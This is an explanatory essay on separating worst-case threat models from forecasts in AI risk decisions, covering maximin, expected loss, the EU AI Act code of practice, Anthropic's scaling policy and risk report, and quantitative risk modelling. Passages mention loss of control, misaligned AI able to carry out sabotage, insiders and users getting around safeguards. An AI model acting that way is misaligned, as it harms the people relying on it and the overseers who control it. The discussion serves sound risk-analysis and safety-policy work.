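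The difference between 260 and 290 is too small to settle the matter, so the analyst would look for the point at which the choice changes. If the near-perfect intruder has a 5 per cent probability, the crews have a lower expected cost than the safeguard when the probability of a storm is above about 9 per cent. The company can probably tell from its decades of weather records whether storms are that likely, whereas it might have argued about the perfect intruder for years. It could also hire the crews now and buy the safeguard later if its testers begin to get through more often.

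*Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* argues that methods that start from probabilities are of limited use for problems of this kind. Robust decision making postpones the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it, since the company still had to ask how likely a storm is. Someone also has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and can easily include one from an idealised threat model because it is vivid.

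### Can a bad enough worst case justify anything?

Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, so it can justify spending out of proportion to the risk. If the company considered only intruders, it would pay up to $999,000 for the safeguard under maximin, because the worst outcome without it is a loss of $1 million. Minimising expected loss would justify a price of $900,000 only if the near-perfect intruder had a probability of about 90 per cent. Under maximin, a modeller can also justify a higher price just by imagining a worse disaster.

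Expected loss has a similar problem when the imagined harm is enormous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worst possible harms deserve attention even at low probabilities, and considers the objection that this would prohibit almost anything. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who talks someone into handing over a wallet by promising a huge reward. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But some of those probabilities come from idealised models, so a decision-maker should first discount them for the chance that the model isn't close enough. In the minister's case the discounted figure was 5.5 per cent, and the reply still worked. It would fail if she gave the model a one in a million chance of being sound and had no other reason to worry.

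Ord and colleagues answer a version of this objection in which the feared act is dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. This answer doesn't cover threat models, because a threat model describes a plausible mechanism. A decision-maker therefore needs to estimate both the harm a precaution would prevent and the harm it would cause. Volunteers in the American smallpox vaccination campaign of 2003 never received the probability they needed for that comparison.

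Cautious assumptions can also compound without anyone intending it. Suppose a modeller sets five independent quantities at cautious values, and the real case has a 10 per cent chance of reaching each one. The chance that it reaches all five is one in 100,000. Someone who reads that each value was "reasonably cautious" could easily mistake the result for something that might happen next year.

Cautious parameter values do not protect against a mistake in the model's structure. Ord and colleagues stress that conservative estimates are not enough, because the theory, the model or the calculation may be wrong. A model of intruders can assume they are extremely skilled and still leave out storms. Money spent based on that model is no longer available for the repair crews needed after a storm.

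### What the EU asks of AI developers

Regulators now require some developers of advanced AI to assess catastrophic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies may also show compliance in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers date from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

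The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced AI models. It names four risks that companies must always consider: weapons such as biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company must write scenarios and then do "risk modelling", which means specifying the pathways that might lead to the harm. The chapter notes that people often call this threat modelling.

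The company must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, which it can do in numbers or in words such as "moderate". When it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin for several kinds of uncertainty. For example, tests may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or users may get around the safeguards. The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't set its size.

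The chapter also describes attackers with limited resources. When companies protect their models from theft, they must plan for threats including outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This standard is closer to the load that an engineer designs a bridge to carry than to a forecast. It is not an upper bound, since a hostile state could spend far more. When companies test what a model can do, they must draw out its abilities at least as well as the misusers in their scenario could.

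A company that follows the code must explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for going ahead would no longer hold. The second requirement is close to what an analyst looks for in robust decision making. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk, which is a forecast. But the measures on risk modelling and risk estimation don't require it to say which assumptions are bounds and which are forecasts. A probability based on a perfect attacker could therefore appear in the same format as one based on a typical attacker.

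### How developers state their threat models

By late 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares these frameworks with the EU code. Meta's scenarios are claims about what is possible, as explained in the opening section.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026) states its threat models as capability thresholds. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers systems that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind. A footnote describes such a team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and says the company is focusing on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors".

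Other parts of the policy are much closer to a worst case. Anthropic thinks that once AI systems can automate research in key fields, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The developer's controls would therefore have to restrain its chief executive too. The threshold for misaligned AI depends on whether a system could plausibly carry out sabotage if it were directed towards that goal. The policy leaves the system's actual goals for later analysis. The table of thresholds therefore mixes realistic attackers, worst-case insiders and conditional claims about AI without labelling which is which.

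Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but doesn't set a numerical limit on the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now says it can't yet specify in detail which tests or protections will be needed.

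Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to a forecast because it assesses particular models. It judges that these models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company, and that protective measures would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if they did. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1 and 70 per cent, which leaves a 0.3 per cent chance of unmitigated misalignment, while another might take them to mean 5 and 55 per cent, which leaves about 2.3 per cent. A decision-maker whose threshold was 1 per cent couldn't tell from the phrases alone whether the risk exceeded it.

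One of the report's claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient. This is a claim about *A* in Ord and colleagues' formula, and stating it separately helps outsiders dispute it separately. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned a risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. The two judgements are compatible for the same reason that the corrected case for the heavy-ion collider was still reassuring.

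Developers also take precautions without publishing a forecast. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and safety work. The company's chief executive said no incident had prompted the decision. Such a delay can be justified even if nobody knows the probability of a disaster, as long as there is good reason to think that probability is above the break-even point.

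### Putting numbers on the path

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes estimating risk numerically by dividing a path to harm into measurable steps and linking each step to what AI models can do. Because many AI risks have no precedent, the first estimates have to come largely from structured questioning of experts, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses. Nuclear engineers, however, can correct their experts' estimates against long records of pump and valve failures.

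*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a method of this kind to cyberattacks, and its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the method. The researchers first estimate the risk from an attack without AI, then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with given scores on two tests of hacking skill. They combine estimates from human experts and language models in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. They then draw values from the uncertain estimates many times to obtain a range for the total risk and see which factors contribute most to the uncertainty.

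One of their main results, the proportional increase in expected harm, can be more reliable than the amounts used to calculate it. Suppose that without AI the electricity company faces three serious attempts a year, each with a 20 per cent chance of causing a $1 million blackout, and that AI raises this to four attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance. Expected harm doubles from $600,000 to $1.2 million. If a blackout really costs $5 million, expected harm still doubles, from $3 million to $6 million. But a $2 million safeguard that removed only the added harm would be worth buying only in the second case, so the company can't make this decision with the ratio alone.

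Expected harm is an average, so these figures are forecasts rather than bounds, and they assume that AI models perform at the stated level. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that risk management has to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is right, but a company should keep such probabilities separate from worst-case assumptions. An analyst would be mixing the two if they multiplied three attempts a year by an average loss of $1 million, assumed an intruder who always succeeds, and reported a risk of $3 million a year.

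| Quantity | Forecast | Upper bound | What the analyst used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Chance of success | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss from each blackout | $1 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| Yearly loss | $0.9 million | $40 million | $3 million |

Her figure is more than three times the forecast and less than a tenth of the upper bound, so the company can't use it as an average to compare with the price of a safeguard, or as a limit when deciding how much money to keep in reserve. If she had labelled each line, the company could have calculated both the average and the limit.
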